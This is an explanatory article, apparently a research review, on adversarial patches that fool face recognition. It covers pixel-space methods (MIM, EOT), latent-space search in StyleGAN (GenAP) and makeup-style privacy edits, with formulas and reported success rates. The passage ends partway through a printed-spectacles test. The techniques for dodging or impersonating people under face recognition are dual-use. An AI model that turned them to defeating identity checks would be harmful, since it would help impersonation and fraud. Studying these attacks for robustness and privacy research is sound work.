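# Adversarial patches optimised in the latent space of GANs and 3D-aware face generators

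## What is an adversarial patch, and what does searching a latent space mean?

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region of an image or object, that makes a computer vision model give a wrong answer. The standard example is a printed spectacle frame that causes a face recognition system to mistake the wearer for someone else. Unlike an ordinary disguise, the pattern is produced by optimisation, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the colours to bring the model closer to the wrong answer.

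Early research on fooling vision models looked for changes too faint for a person to notice, spread over every pixel of a picture. Such changes rarely survive outside the computer, because printers lose fine detail, and lighting and camera angle vary (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023, *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*). Attacks on real cameras therefore used a strong, visible pattern in a small area. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) showed that a single printed picture could make an image classifier report whatever object the attacker chose, in any scene and under many changes of position and lighting.

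There are two ways to search for the pattern. Pixel-space optimisation adjusts the patch's colour values directly. Latent-space optimisation produces the patch with an image generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and adjusts only the list. The experiments that established latent-space optimisation date mostly from 2021 to 2024 and targeted face recognition models of that time or earlier.

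### From a face to a list of numbers

Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe a pipeline broadly similar to the one engineers used a decade ago. A detector finds the face in the photograph, and an alignment step shifts, rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A deep neural network then converts the aligned crop into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and a matching step compares that vector with one on file.

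Two older models recur throughout the patch literature. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), built at Google, turns each face into a vector of 128 numbers. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) takes a crop of 112 by 112 pixels and outputs a vector of 512. Both learn to give photographs of one person nearby vectors and photographs of different people distant ones. During training, ArcFace adds a fixed penalty to the angle between a face's vector and the centre of that person's cluster, which makes the clusters tighter than correct sorting alone would require.

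Both models also scale vectors to a common length, so every face becomes a point on a sphere. Write f(a) and f(b) for the unit-length vectors of two photographs and θ for the angle between them. The squared distance is then

D(a, b) = ‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

The squared distance runs from 0 for identical vectors to 4 for opposite ones. Some papers report distance and others report cosine similarity (the value of cos θ), but the formula converts one into the other. Schroff and colleagues illustrate their model with a threshold of 1.1, below which a pair counts as the same person. This corresponds to a cosine similarity above 0.45.

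Setting the threshold means trading off the risk of accepting strangers against the risk of rejecting the rightful owner. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) sets it for each attacked model at the point of highest accuracy on 6,000 labelled pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public test set on which all the models scored above 99%. High accuracy on ordinary photographs gives little protection against an attacker, who only needs to land on the desired side of the threshold and doesn't have to reproduce anyone's vector.

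This one-to-one comparison is called face verification, and it is how a phone unlocks by face. Face identification compares one photograph with a whole gallery and returns the closest person. Most published results from patch experiments are for verification.

### What the attacker wants and knows

Someone attacking such a system wants either to avoid being recognised as themselves (dodging) or to be recognised as a particular other person (impersonation). *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defines both goals in terms of the threshold. Dodging starts with two photographs of the same person, whose distance D is below the threshold, and pushes D above it. Impersonation starts with photographs of two different people and brings D below the threshold. The attacker therefore maximises a quantity L, which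 is D for dodging and −D for impersonation. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end on the side of the threshold the attacker wanted.

Impersonation is usually harder than dodging because the patch has to move the face's vector into one small region of the sphere, while a dodging patch can move it away from the wearer's own identity in almost any direction.

How a patch is optimised also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the target model's parameters and can compute the gradient of L, which gives how fast L rises or falls as each pixel brightens. A black-box attacker, who lacks the parameters, can instead send the target thousands of trial images, but Xiao and colleagues rule this out as unrealistic for a deployed system. The remaining option is to optimise the patch on a surrogate model, whose gradients the attacker can compute, and hope that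 it also works on the target. Success against a model that was not used in the optimisation is called transfer.

Transfer is surprising because the two models may differ in design and training data. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) attributes it to models trained for the same task learning similar decision boundaries around a given image. But these boundaries are only partly similar, so a search that exploits the surrogate's peculiarities will find patterns that don't fool the target.

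### Searching pixel by pixel

Let x be the attacker's photograph, p a second image of the same size that holds the patch, and M the mask, a map with a one at each pixel the patch may occupy and a zero everywhere else. The altered photograph is

x′ = x(1 − M) + pM

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where M is zero the original face shows through, and where M is one the patch replaces it. Xiao and colleagues used one mask in the shape of a spectacle frame and another in the shape of a respirator. Attacks with invisible changes may touch every pixel but must keep each change tiny. The patch formula reverses this: it limits where the changes go and, by itself, sets no limit on their size.

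The simplest way to improve p is to take the gradient, keep only its signs, and move every pixel by the same small amount up or down. Repeating the step many times makes a strong attack on the surrogate, but often a poor one on anything else. Dong and colleagues added momentum to this loop, which gave the momentum iterative method, or MIM:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here ∇L is the current gradient, and dividing it by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, puts the gradients from all steps on one scale. The running total g accumulates these gradients, μ sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step, and α is the step size. When μ is zero, the method reduces to repeated sign steps without momentum. When μ is one, a pixel whose gradient has had the same sign for ten steps does not reverse direction because of a single opposing gradient, so the search moves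 past small local optima where it would otherwise get stuck.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary image classifiers with faint whole-image changes, using one network, Inception v3, as surrogate and a relative, Inception v4, as target:

| Method | Success on the surrogate | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| Repeated sign steps | 100.0% | 22.8% |
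| Repeated sign steps with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% |

Repetition without momentum raised the success rate on the surrogate but lowered it on the target. Adding momentum kept the gain on the surrogate and more than doubled the success rate on the target. These figures are from 2017, but the method is still a common starting point. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) builds on the same family of steps and explains the benefit of momentum in the same way.

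MIM has no means of coping with a head that moves. For that, researchers use expectation over transformation, or EOT, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Instead of maximising L for one picture, EOT maximises its average over a chosen range of random changes t, such as rotation, rescaling, brighter or dimmer light and camera noise:

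maximise the average of L(t(x′)) over random t

The program can't compute that average exactly, so at each step it applies a few random transformations and averages the resulting gradients. Each transformation must be differentiable so that a gradient can pass from the transformed picture back to the patch. Rendering a 3D object is differentiable because, with the pose fixed, every pixel is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface.

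Athalye and colleagues used EOT to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would call it a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16, and was correct in two. A baseball coloured to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100. Making an object robust to a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to it. EOT also provides robustness only to the conditions included in the optimisation. If these are flat rotations and shifts, the patch is not optimised for a face turning away from the camera.

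MIM and EOT are easy to combine, because the averaged gradient can replace ∇L in the momentum formula. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending against patches, uses the two as its pixel-space baselines, with 150 steps per patch and ten random samples per step for EOT.

### StyleGAN and its latent spaces

The generators in this literature mostly come from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has two networks: a generator that produces images from random numbers, and a discriminator that learns to distinguish those images from real photographs. The two are trained against each other until the generated images are hard to tell from real ones. After training, the discriminator can be discarded, and the generator is a fixed function G that turns a latent code, the list of input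 numbers, into an image. The latent space is the set of all possible codes.

StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), has several latent spaces, and the choice among them matters a good deal for attacks. The first, Z, holds lists of 512 numbers drawn from a bell curve. Random draws from Z must reproduce the mix of faces in the training data, so if the data contain almost no examples of some combination of features, the layout of features in Z has to curve around that combination. A small mapping network therefore converts each code into another list of 512 numbers in a second space, W. Draws from W don't have to follow a fixed distribution, so features like age or hair length can vary along straighter lines there.

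The code from W then enters the image-drawing network at 18 layers, whose resolution rises from 4 by 4 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At each layer, the code rescales the network's internal feature maps. The early, coarse layers control pose, face shape and whether the person wears glasses. The middle layers control smaller facial features, and the last layers control mostly colour and fine texture.

Normally all 18 layers receive the same 512-number code. Giving each layer its own code produces the extended space W+, with 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. The usual reference for W+ is *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019), which tackled GAN inversion, the task of finding the code that reproduces a given photograph. It kept the generator fixed and adjusted the code by gradient steps until the generated picture resembled the photograph. This gave reasonable results in W+ but not in Z or W.

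StyleGAN also takes a separate grid of random values, called noise, at each layer. Changing the noise moves individual hairs, freckles and skin pores without changing identity or pose.

These spaces are also used for things other than faces. *Parameterization method of reservoir properties for ensemble-based data assimilation* (2026) searches StyleGAN's intermediate space for models of underground reservoirs. An attacker might search the space for much the same reason, because the generator turns any code the search finds into something that looks like its training data.

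### Moving the search into the generator

Latent-space optimisation makes one substitution in the patch formula. The free image p becomes G(w), the picture the generator draws from the code w:

x′ = x(1 − M) + G(w)M

The generator draws an entire face, and the mask cuts the spectacle frame or respirator out of it. Xiao and colleagues applied this approach to face recognition in 2021 with their method, GenAP. The objective L and the surrogate model stay the same, and the only difference is which numbers the search adjusts.

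To see what this does to the search, take one number wⱼ in the code and nudge it. Many pixels of the patch change at once, each by its own amount, and each change affects L. Adding up the effects gives the chain rule:

∂L/∂wⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂pᵢ)(∂Gᵢ/∂wⱼ)

For all the code's numbers together this becomes

latent gradient = Jᵀ × pixel gradient

where J, the Jacobian of G, is a table with one row per pixel value and one column per number in the code. Each column of J is itself a picture, showing how the image changes when one number moves: the eyebrows thicken, say, or the skin darkens. The formula compares the change the surrogate's gradient calls for with each of these pictures in turn and records how well they agree. Suppose the gradient calls for a fine checkerboard on the bridge of the nose. If no column contains anything like a checkerboard, nor any combination of columns, that part of the gradient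 multiplies out to zero and has no influence on the step.

To first order, a latent step of size η changes the patch by ηJJᵀ times the pixel gradient, where J is the Jacobian of the generator with respect to the latent code. This change is always a linear combination of the columns of J, so the step can only change the patch in ways the generator can produce.

A generator with one input and two output pixels illustrates the drawback of searching a latent space. Let G(w) = (w, w), so both pixels always have the same brightness. Let the pixel gradient be (3, −1), so brightening the first pixel helps the attack and brightening the second hurts it. Let the step size be 0.1.

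In pixel space the step is 0.1 × (3, −1) = (0.3, −0.1). The objective rises by about 3 × 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 1.0, and the two pixel values end up 0.4 apart.

In latent space J is a single column, (1, 1), and the latent gradient is 3 − 1 = 2. The code rises by 0.2, and so do both pixels. The objective rises by about 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. This is less than the pixel-space step achieved, but the two pixels are still equal, as they are in every image this generator can produce. The pixel gradient, (3, −1), is the sum of (1, 1), which changes both pixels equally, and (2, −2), which moves them in opposite directions. The latent step loses the second part because the generator cannot produce unequal pixels.

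The ratio of 1.0 to 0.4 depends on how the generator scales its input, so its exact value matters little. With G(w) = (2w, 2w), the same step size would raise the objective by 1.6, more than the pixel step did, because the pixels would change more. When both steps cover the same distance in pixel space, the direct step always does at least as well, and here it raises the objective by 1.0, compared with about 0.45 for the latent step. Taking more steps does not close the gap. If brightness must stay between 0 and 1 and the gradient never changes, the pixel search ends at (1, 0) with a score of 3, while the latent search ends at (1, 1) with a score of 2.

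Real generators have far more freedom than this one, and how much depends on the space searched. Xiao and colleagues tested each of the spaces of StyleGAN2, a later version of the same design, in white-box impersonation attacks on ArcFace, using a spectacle-frame mask and 400 pairs of celebrity photographs. The search succeeded in 41.75% of cases in Z, 95.75% in W and 100% in W+, compared with 99% for MIM in pixel space. Restricting the search to Z therefore weakened the attack severely, while restricting it to W+ did not, at least when the attacker has the model's gradients.

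Part of that order follows from how the spaces are built. Any image that Z can produce has a code in W, and any image from W has a code in W+ with all 18 lists equal, so each space can produce everything the previous one can and more. The noise inputs do not fit this pattern. Searching them alone succeeded in only 20.75% of cases, even though the noise grids of a full-size StyleGAN hold about 2.8 million values and W+ has only 9,216. Xiao and colleagues say W+ has many more degrees of freedom than the other spaces, but by this count that cannot be right for noise. A better explanation is that the noise values control details such as the positions of hairs and pores, and changing these has little effect on a feature vector meant to ignore them.

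The flexibility that makes W+ powerful also makes it less regular. Abdal and colleagues used a StyleGAN trained only on faces to invert other kinds of pictures, and in W+ they got passable cats, dogs, paintings and even cars. The codes for these images were far from the code of the average face, at a distance of about 83 for cars compared with 31 for real faces. A search in W+ that isn't constrained to stay near the average can end up just as far away, and the resulting pattern will be something the generator can produce but not necessarily part of a face.

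## How were generative models first used to make adversarial images?

Researchers began using generators to attack vision models around 2017, four years before GenAP. Their methods differ in what they optimise. Some adjust the generator's weights until it produces adversarial images. Others keep the generator fixed and search for a latent code, as GenAP does. A third group optimises an edit to a photograph of a real person. These groups overlap because some editing methods also search a latent space, but their output must still look like the person in the photograph.

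### Training the generator to produce attacks

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) tried to make spectacles that fool face recognition without making bystanders suspicious. Their 2016 method adjusted the pixels of the spectacles and used hand-written penalties for abrupt colour changes and unprintable colours, but people could still tell the results from real designs. Nobody had a formula for "inconspicuous", so the team used 16,680 training images as examples instead. They made these from pictures of real spectacles, transferring every pattern to the same shape.

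They first trained an ordinary GAN on these images, whose generator turned 25 random numbers into a picture of spectacles. They then continued the training with a face recogniser attached, and called the result an adversarial generative net. At each update of the generator, the program pasted generated spectacles onto photographs of the attacker and computed two gradients. One pointed towards spectacles that the discriminator would accept as real, the other towards spectacles that would make the recogniser err. After bringing both to the same length, the program moved the generator's weights along

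κ × (realism gradient) + (1 − κ) × (attack gradient)

with κ = 0.25. For impersonation, the attack gradient raised the probability of the chosen person and lowered everyone else's. For dodging, it lowered the wearer's own.

Changing the generator's weights also changes the range of images it can produce. Only the discriminator keeps that range close to real spectacles, and it does so imperfectly. Sharif and colleagues stopped after at most one pass through the training data because longer runs gave conspicuous results.

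The team had full access to the recognisers, which identified either 10 or 143 people. In digital tests the generator had no clear advantage over the 2016 method. Against one 143-person model, it achieved impersonation in 88% of attempts, compared with 98% for the older method. The generator did better when three of the researchers wore printed versions and moved their heads in front of a camera. Averaged over the three wearers and four recognisers, dodging worked in 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the older method, and impersonation in 68%, compared with 31%. The impersonation figure is somewhat inflated because the team replaced targets that proved too hard with others drawn at random. It went through 22 targets to get 12 results, which still ranged from 3% to 100%.

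AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, also trains a generator, but for faint changes across the whole image. The generator takes a picture x and outputs a change G(x). Training minimises

L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge

L_adv falls as the target classifier's output moves towards the wrong answer. L_GAN falls as x + G(x) becomes harder for the discriminator to distinguish from a real picture. L_hinge is zero until the perturbation exceeds a set size, so AdvGAN keeps the traditional limit on its size.

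AdvGAN's main benefit was speed. Once trained, the generator made 1,000 adversarial images in under a hundredth of a second, while optimising them one by one took more than three hours. AdvGAN fooled Inception v3 on all 100 test photographs. Crowd workers asked to pick the more realistic picture from each pair chose the adversarial one 49.4% of the time, close to chance. This is weak evidence that the discriminator helped, though, because no pixel had changed by more than 1% of its range. The paper's headline figure of 92.76% is the accuracy that a defended classifier kept under attack in a public contest on handwritten digits, so the attack succeeded only about 7% of the time.

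### Searching a fixed generator

A generator trained to attack one recogniser has to be trained again for the next. A fixed generator needs only ordinary images for its training and works with any classifier. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN on unlabelled pictures, then trained a second network, the inverter I, to map a picture back to a latent code. Given a picture x and a classifier f, they looked for the nearest code that changes the classifier's answer:

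minimise ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The program samples random codes at growing distances from I(x) and tests the classifier on the picture generated from each code. This takes many queries but doesn't require gradients, so it also works on random forests, which are collections of decision trees and have no gradients.

The generator and the short distance from the original code are both meant to keep the picture plausible. In a pilot study with handwritten digits, participants found the changes more natural than those from a single sign step in pixel space 78% of the time, though the study used only 20 digits and had 13 responses to each question. Participants thought 88% of the digits made to fool a random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those made to fool LeNet, a small neural network. LeNet was the more accurate classifier, and the search had to go further from the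 original code to fool it. The generator is therefore less reliable at keeping pictures natural when the classifier is more accurate.

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did without an original picture altogether. Their generator takes a latent code z and a label, such as "3", and draws a picture of that class. The search looks for a code whose picture is a 3 to a person and some other digit to the classifier f. It minimises

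L = −log f(target | G(z, source)) + λ₁ × average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ log c(source | G(z, source))

The first term falls as f becomes more confident in the wrong label. The second is zero while every number in the code stays within ε of its value in a random starting code z⁰. Without this term, every search might end at the same picture. The third term uses a separate classifier c, trained together with the generator, to keep the picture in its intended class.

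Song and colleagues tested the method on two certified defences, classifiers with a mathematical proof that small changes to a picture cannot alter their answers. For the stronger one, the proof guaranteed that attacks changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range would succeed at most 5.8% of the time, but the generated digits succeeded 88.8% of the time. The researchers point out that this does not refute the proof, because the proof covers only small changes to existing pictures, and the digits were new.

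Searching a generator's latent space was not enough by itself to produce images that reliably fooled other models. An ordinarily trained network still correctly classified 92.7% of the digits that Song and colleagues had generated to fool a different model.

### Why people have to check the label

A small perturbation does not change an image's correct label, so a 3 with invisible noise on it is still a 3. If the size of the change is not limited, a search for a 3 that the classifier mislabels can produce a clear 8 instead, and the classifier is then correct to label it "8". Zhao and colleagues had cases close to this. To move a classifier from "church" to "tower", their search sharpened roofs and narrowed buildings, but it also turned a tree into a tower. They acknowledged that large changes can produce a picture of a different class.

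Song and colleagues therefore used human judgement to define an unrestricted adversarial example as any picture that looks legitimate to people but that the classifier labels differently from them. They showed each picture to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, and took the majority vote as the true label. Workers could choose any of the possible labels, or "N/A" if the picture was not legitimate or belonged to no class. In a trial on ordinary digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels.

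The 88.8% above is the share of pictures that the workers' vote assigned to the intended digit. The test included only pictures that the classifier had misclassified. For the digit 1 the share was only 57.3%, so without the vote more than two fifths of the pictures for that digit would have been wrongly counted as successes.

The classifier c cannot replace the workers, because a picture can satisfy c and still look unrealistic to a person, as *AT-GAN* (2019), which proposes a related attack, notes. A picture that passes the workers' vote can still look artificial too. When people saw a generated digit beside a real one, they picked out the generated one 78.2% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. They spotted conventional perturbations, enlarged to reach a similar success rate, more often, at 87.6%.

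Labels are harder for people to check on faces than on digits. Almost anyone can tell a 3 from an 8, but in face recognition the label is a person's identity, and a crowd worker may not be able to tell whether an altered image of a stranger still shows the same person. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking a classifier that sorted faces into male and female.

### Editing a photograph of a real person

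An alternative is to start from someone's photograph and allow only edits that should leave the person recognisable. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, used a network that changes one attribute of a face, such as hair colour. Its encoder turns a photograph into a feature map, a grid of numbers, and its decoder turns the map back into a picture. They computed one map for the original face and one for the edited face, and mixed the two:

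mixed map = β × original map + (1 − β) × edited map

Here β holds a weight between 0 and 1 for each entry in the map. The search adjusts these weights to bring the decoded face's feature vector close to the target person's, while penalising differences between neighbouring weights. The picture stays plausible because each entry lies between its values for two believable faces and the penalty keeps β from becoming noisy.

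The separate weights were essential, because impersonation succeeded in all white-box attempts with them but in only 0.08% with a single weight that interpolated between the original attribute and the edited one. On Face++, a commercial verification service, SemanticAdv had a success rate of 67.69%, compared with 56.12% for the best pixel-space method. Its lead was smaller on AliYun, another commercial service, at 19.5% to 18% under the stricter threshold. The pixel-space methods had to keep their changes faint while SemanticAdv did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search space. Qiu and colleagues chose 17 attributes, mostly expressions and hair colours, that they considered unlikely to alter a person's identity. Their crowd workers judged whether the pictures looked reasonable, not whether they showed the same person.

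Later work turned the technique to privacy: people alter their own photographs before posting them, so that a face recognition company cannot match them. Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar (2023), in *CLIP2Protect*, began with GAN inversion in StyleGAN2 and then fine-tuned the generator's weights until it reproduced the photograph almost perfectly. From then on they kept the generator fixed and adjusted the code w to minimise

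L = L_adv + 0.5 L_clip + 0.01 L_latent

L_adv is the distance to a chosen target person minus the distance to the original photograph, so it combines impersonation with dodging. L_clip makes the changes look like makeup. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and text in a shared space. L_clip is lowest when the image has moved through that space in the same direction as the text moves from "face" to a phrase such as "red lipstick". L_latent keeps the latent code near its starting point. The search also changes only the later StyleGAN layers, which preserves pose and face shape.

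Shamshad and colleagues tested CLIP2Protect on four face recognition models, using three as surrogates and attacking the fourth, then rotating the roles. On average, 64.90% of the altered photographs passed as the target person, compared with 52.84% for an earlier makeup method and 30.63% for MIM in pixel space. Against FaceNet, however, a noise-based method did better on one of the two photo collections, reaching 63.50% compared with 47.91% for CLIP2Protect.

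Varying the weight on L_latent shows how much keeping the images plausible weakens the attack. FID is a standard measure of how much a set of images differs from real photographs, and lower is better.

| Weight on L_latent | FID | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.6 | 31.2% |
| 0.05 | 25.2 | 57.4% |
| 0.01 | 27.8 | 76.2% |
| 0 | 43.2 | 93.6% |

Letting the search change all the layers also raised the success rate, but the faces became those of other people.

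Several later methods replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in many steps. *DiffAM* (2024) uses one to transfer makeup from a reference picture. *MASQUE* uses one to confine the makeup to chosen areas, because earlier generative methods often left artefacts across the whole picture. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026) edits the emotion a face shows, and still describes building an effective attack into CLIP-guided edits as an open challenge.

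### A whole face or something to wear

Editing a whole face suits photographs posted online because the owner of the file controls every pixel that the recogniser receives. An attacker in front of a live camera can change only what they wear, and the experiments above show two drawbacks of this restriction.

A printed patch gives the attacker less control over the image. Sharif and colleagues' generator fooled a 143-person model in 88% of digital impersonations. When three people wore the printed spectacles, the model mistook them for their targets with high confidence in 41%, 0% and 0% of video frames. A patch also limits the area the attacker can change. Among the methods that Shamshad and colleagues compared, one that altered only the region around the eyes gave by far the most realistic pictures, with an FID of 4.23 compared with 26.62 for CLIP2Protect, but its average success rate was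 14.72%. They blame the small editable region for the weak transfer of wearable patches in general.

In return, a patch largely removes the labelling problem, because someone who puts on spectacles is still the same person and no vote is needed to confirm it. CLIP2Protect has to leave StyleGAN's early layers untouched so that friends still recognise the face. But a patch search can use all 18 layers, including those that turn the generated face into someone else, because only the part inside the mask is visible.

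## Why do patches drawn by a face generator fool models they were not made for?

A patch optimised in pixel space almost always fools its surrogate model but fools other models much less often. Xiao and colleagues narrowed this gap in 2021 with GenAP, which optimises patches in a generator's latent space. When they optimised patches on ArcFace and tested them on CosFace, another face recognition model, impersonation succeeded in 58.25% of cases, compared with 36.75% for a similar search in pixel space. Their explanation is that a pixel-space search can fit the surrogate's peculiarities, while a face generator mostly draws facial features, to which all face recognition models respond in related ways.

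### Overfitting to the surrogate

A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training data and then does badly on new data. Dong and colleagues applied this idea to attacks, where the optimiser fits a picture to a surrogate model, so the surrogate takes the place of the training data. In these terms, a single sign step underfits the surrogate, and repeated steps without momentum overfit it.

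The pattern they found in 2017 still holds in a recent benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). With the image classifier ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a single-step attack fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and another classifier, VGG-16, 54.6% of the time. Repeating the step raised the success rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered it on VGG-16 to 36.5%. Adding momentum raised the rate on VGG-16 to 57.9%.

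Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, gave the analogy a mathematical form. Let S(p) be the attacker's objective for a patch p, averaged over the surrogates, and let T(p) be its average over all the models the attacker might face. The search returns the patch p that maximises S, but the attacker would rather have p*, the patch that maximises T. The shortfall is

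T(p*) − T(p) = [T(p*) − S(p*)] + [S(p*) − S(p)] + [S(p) − T(p)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because p has the highest S. Each of the other two brackets is at most the largest difference between S and T for any patch the search can return, so the shortfall is at most twice that difference.

Restricting the search can therefore help if it removes the patches on which the surrogate and the other models disagree most, but it can also hurt, because p* may be among the patches removed. For example, a search that could return only one harmless patch would have no shortfall, but it would never succeed either. The argument also assumes that surrogates and targets are samples from one population of models. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes that the two populations may differ considerably in practice, which widens the gap.

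Optimising for longer can improve transfer, so overfitting in this sense isn't simply a result of too many steps. In *Face-Off* (2020), a study of altering photographs to defeat face recognition, attacks with 800 steps transferred better than attacks with 100. Yao and colleagues also found that success against an unseen network rose steadily over 20 steps with momentum. Varying where the search starts and how far it can go gives better evidence of overfitting in patches.

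### Two signs of trouble in pixel space

Xiao and colleagues first built the strongest pixel-space attacks they could, which they called transferable adversarial patches, or TAP. TAP-MIM applies the momentum method only within the mask. TAP-TIDIM also randomly transforms the picture before computing each gradient, then blurs the gradient so that neighbouring pixels tend to change together. The random transformation comes from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), which adapted it from the training of neural networks. A limit, ε, caps how far each pixel may move from its starting value on a scale of 0 to 255.

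TAP-TIDIM starts from the attacker's own face. A variant, TAP-TIDIMv2, starts from the target person's photograph instead, which raised impersonation of CosFace from 36.75% to 49.75%. Both searches had a limit of ε = 40, so TAP-TIDIMv2 stayed within 40 levels of the target's own features, in a region that the original search could not fully reach. The team concluded that the original search was getting stuck, since a search with no limit on pixel changes could reach the better patch from either starting point. They acknowledged the effect of the limit in a footnote, but replied that removing it made the original search worse.

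That reply rests on their second experiment, which is more convincing. Using ArcFace as the surrogate and 200 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, they gradually raised the limit ε. Success on CosFace and FaceNet rose until ε reached about 40, then fell. A higher limit still permits every patch that a lower one does, so the best available patch cannot have become worse, and the search must have been choosing patches that transferred less well.

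### How GenAP works

GenAP searches the latent space of StyleGAN2 by starting from a random code and adjusting it with Adam, a standard optimiser. The main version searches W+ and the noise inputs together. A variant, GenAP-DI, adds the random transformations from TAP-TIDIM.

Xiao and colleagues set two requirements for the generator. It needs enough capacity, meaning that its latent space contains patches that fool the surrogate. It also needs regularity, meaning that the surrogate and the target respond to its patches in related ways, so that success on the surrogate helps predict success on the target. Regularity is the benefit of restricting the search to the latent space, and the drawback is that the restriction can reduce capacity.

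### The gain over pixel-space patches

The main test used the spectacle-frame mask and, for each of the two goals, 400 pairs of photographs from CelebA-HQ, a high-quality collection of celebrity pictures. With ArcFace as surrogate, the success rates on two unseen models were:

| Patch | Dodging, CosFace | Dodging, FaceNet | Impersonation, CosFace | Impersonation, FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's features pasted in | not tested | not tested | 37.00% | 30.00% |
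| TAP-MIM | 18.00% | 64.75% | 31.00% | 23.25% |
| TAP-TIDIM | 29.75% | 70.50% | 36.75% | 27.25% |
| TAP-TIDIMv2 | not tested | not tested | 49.75% | 34.25% |
| GenAP | 61.00% | 93.75% | 58.25% | 46.25% |
| GenAP-DI | 50.50% | 86.00% | 53.00% | 41.00% |

All the optimised patches fooled ArcFace itself at least 98.75% of the time, so the differences in the table are differences in transfer.

For the baseline in the first row, the team cut the spectacle-shaped region out of the target's photograph and pasted it onto the attacker's, with no optimisation. Pasting fooled CosFace about as often as TAP-TIDIM did, and FaceNet slightly more often. So on unseen models, TAP-TIDIM's hundreds of pixel-space steps, which began from the attacker's face, did no better than copying the target's eyes and eyebrows. GenAP beat pasting by 21 points on CosFace, so it was doing more than reproducing the target's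 features. Xiao and colleagues say it finds features that work in combination with the rest of the attacker's face.

The size of the dodging gain is harder to interpret because Xiao and colleagues report the pixel-space limit inconsistently. Their main text gives ε = 40, but their appendix gives 40 only for impersonation and 255, which is no limit, for dodging. If the appendix is right, the dodging comparison is between GenAP and a pixel search at a setting that had shown overfitting in the impersonation tests. The impersonation comparison avoids this problem, and GenAP leads the best pixel-space method there by 8.5 points on CosFace and 12 on FaceNet. With 400 pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about 2.5 points.

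Random transformations improved the pixel-space patches, but adding them to GenAP (GenAP-DI) made the results worse in all four columns. Xiao and colleagues describe the two versions as similar, though a drop from 61.00% to 50.50% is not small. The generator may have already removed most of the overfitting, so the transformations made the search harder and brought little benefit.

GenAP also led on two commercial services whose models the team could not inspect. On Face++, its impersonation attempts succeeded in 34.25% of cases, compared with 25.25% for TAP-TIDIMv2 and 24.25% for pasting. On AliYun, the rates were 17.00%, 7.50% and 9.00%, respectively. GenAP also beat TAP-TIDIMv2 on CosFace with a respirator-shaped mask (48.50% to 42.50%) and in face identification with a gallery of 400 people (34.25% to 25.75%).

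### When FaceNet is the surrogate

GenAP's advantage in impersonation disappeared when the team optimised the patches on FaceNet. On CelebA-HQ, GenAP succeeded in 27.50% of cases on ArcFace and 24.50% on CosFace, while TAP-TIDIMv2 reached 30.00% and 33.00%. Pasting, which needs no optimisation or surrogate model, did better than both, at 47.25% and 37.00%.

Limited capacity seems to be part of the reason GenAP's patches transferred poorly from FaceNet. The latent search was weaker even before transfer, fooling FaceNet itself in 90.25% of cases, compared with 97.75% for TAP-TIDIMv2. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, since TAP-TIDIMv2 also transferred poorly from FaceNet. On the lower-quality photographs of Labeled Faces in the Wild, GenAP was ahead on ArcFace, at 24.50% to 16.50%, and level on CosFace. For dodging, GenAP was ahead without exception. Patches made on FaceNet fooled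 ArcFace in 35.75% of cases with GenAP and in at most 2.50% with the pixel-space methods.

### A test with one volunteer

Xiao and colleagues also printed spectacle frames optimised using ArcFace. One volunteer wore them on camera to impersonate three people, and the team compared 100 random stills from each video with the target's photograph. The figures are cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

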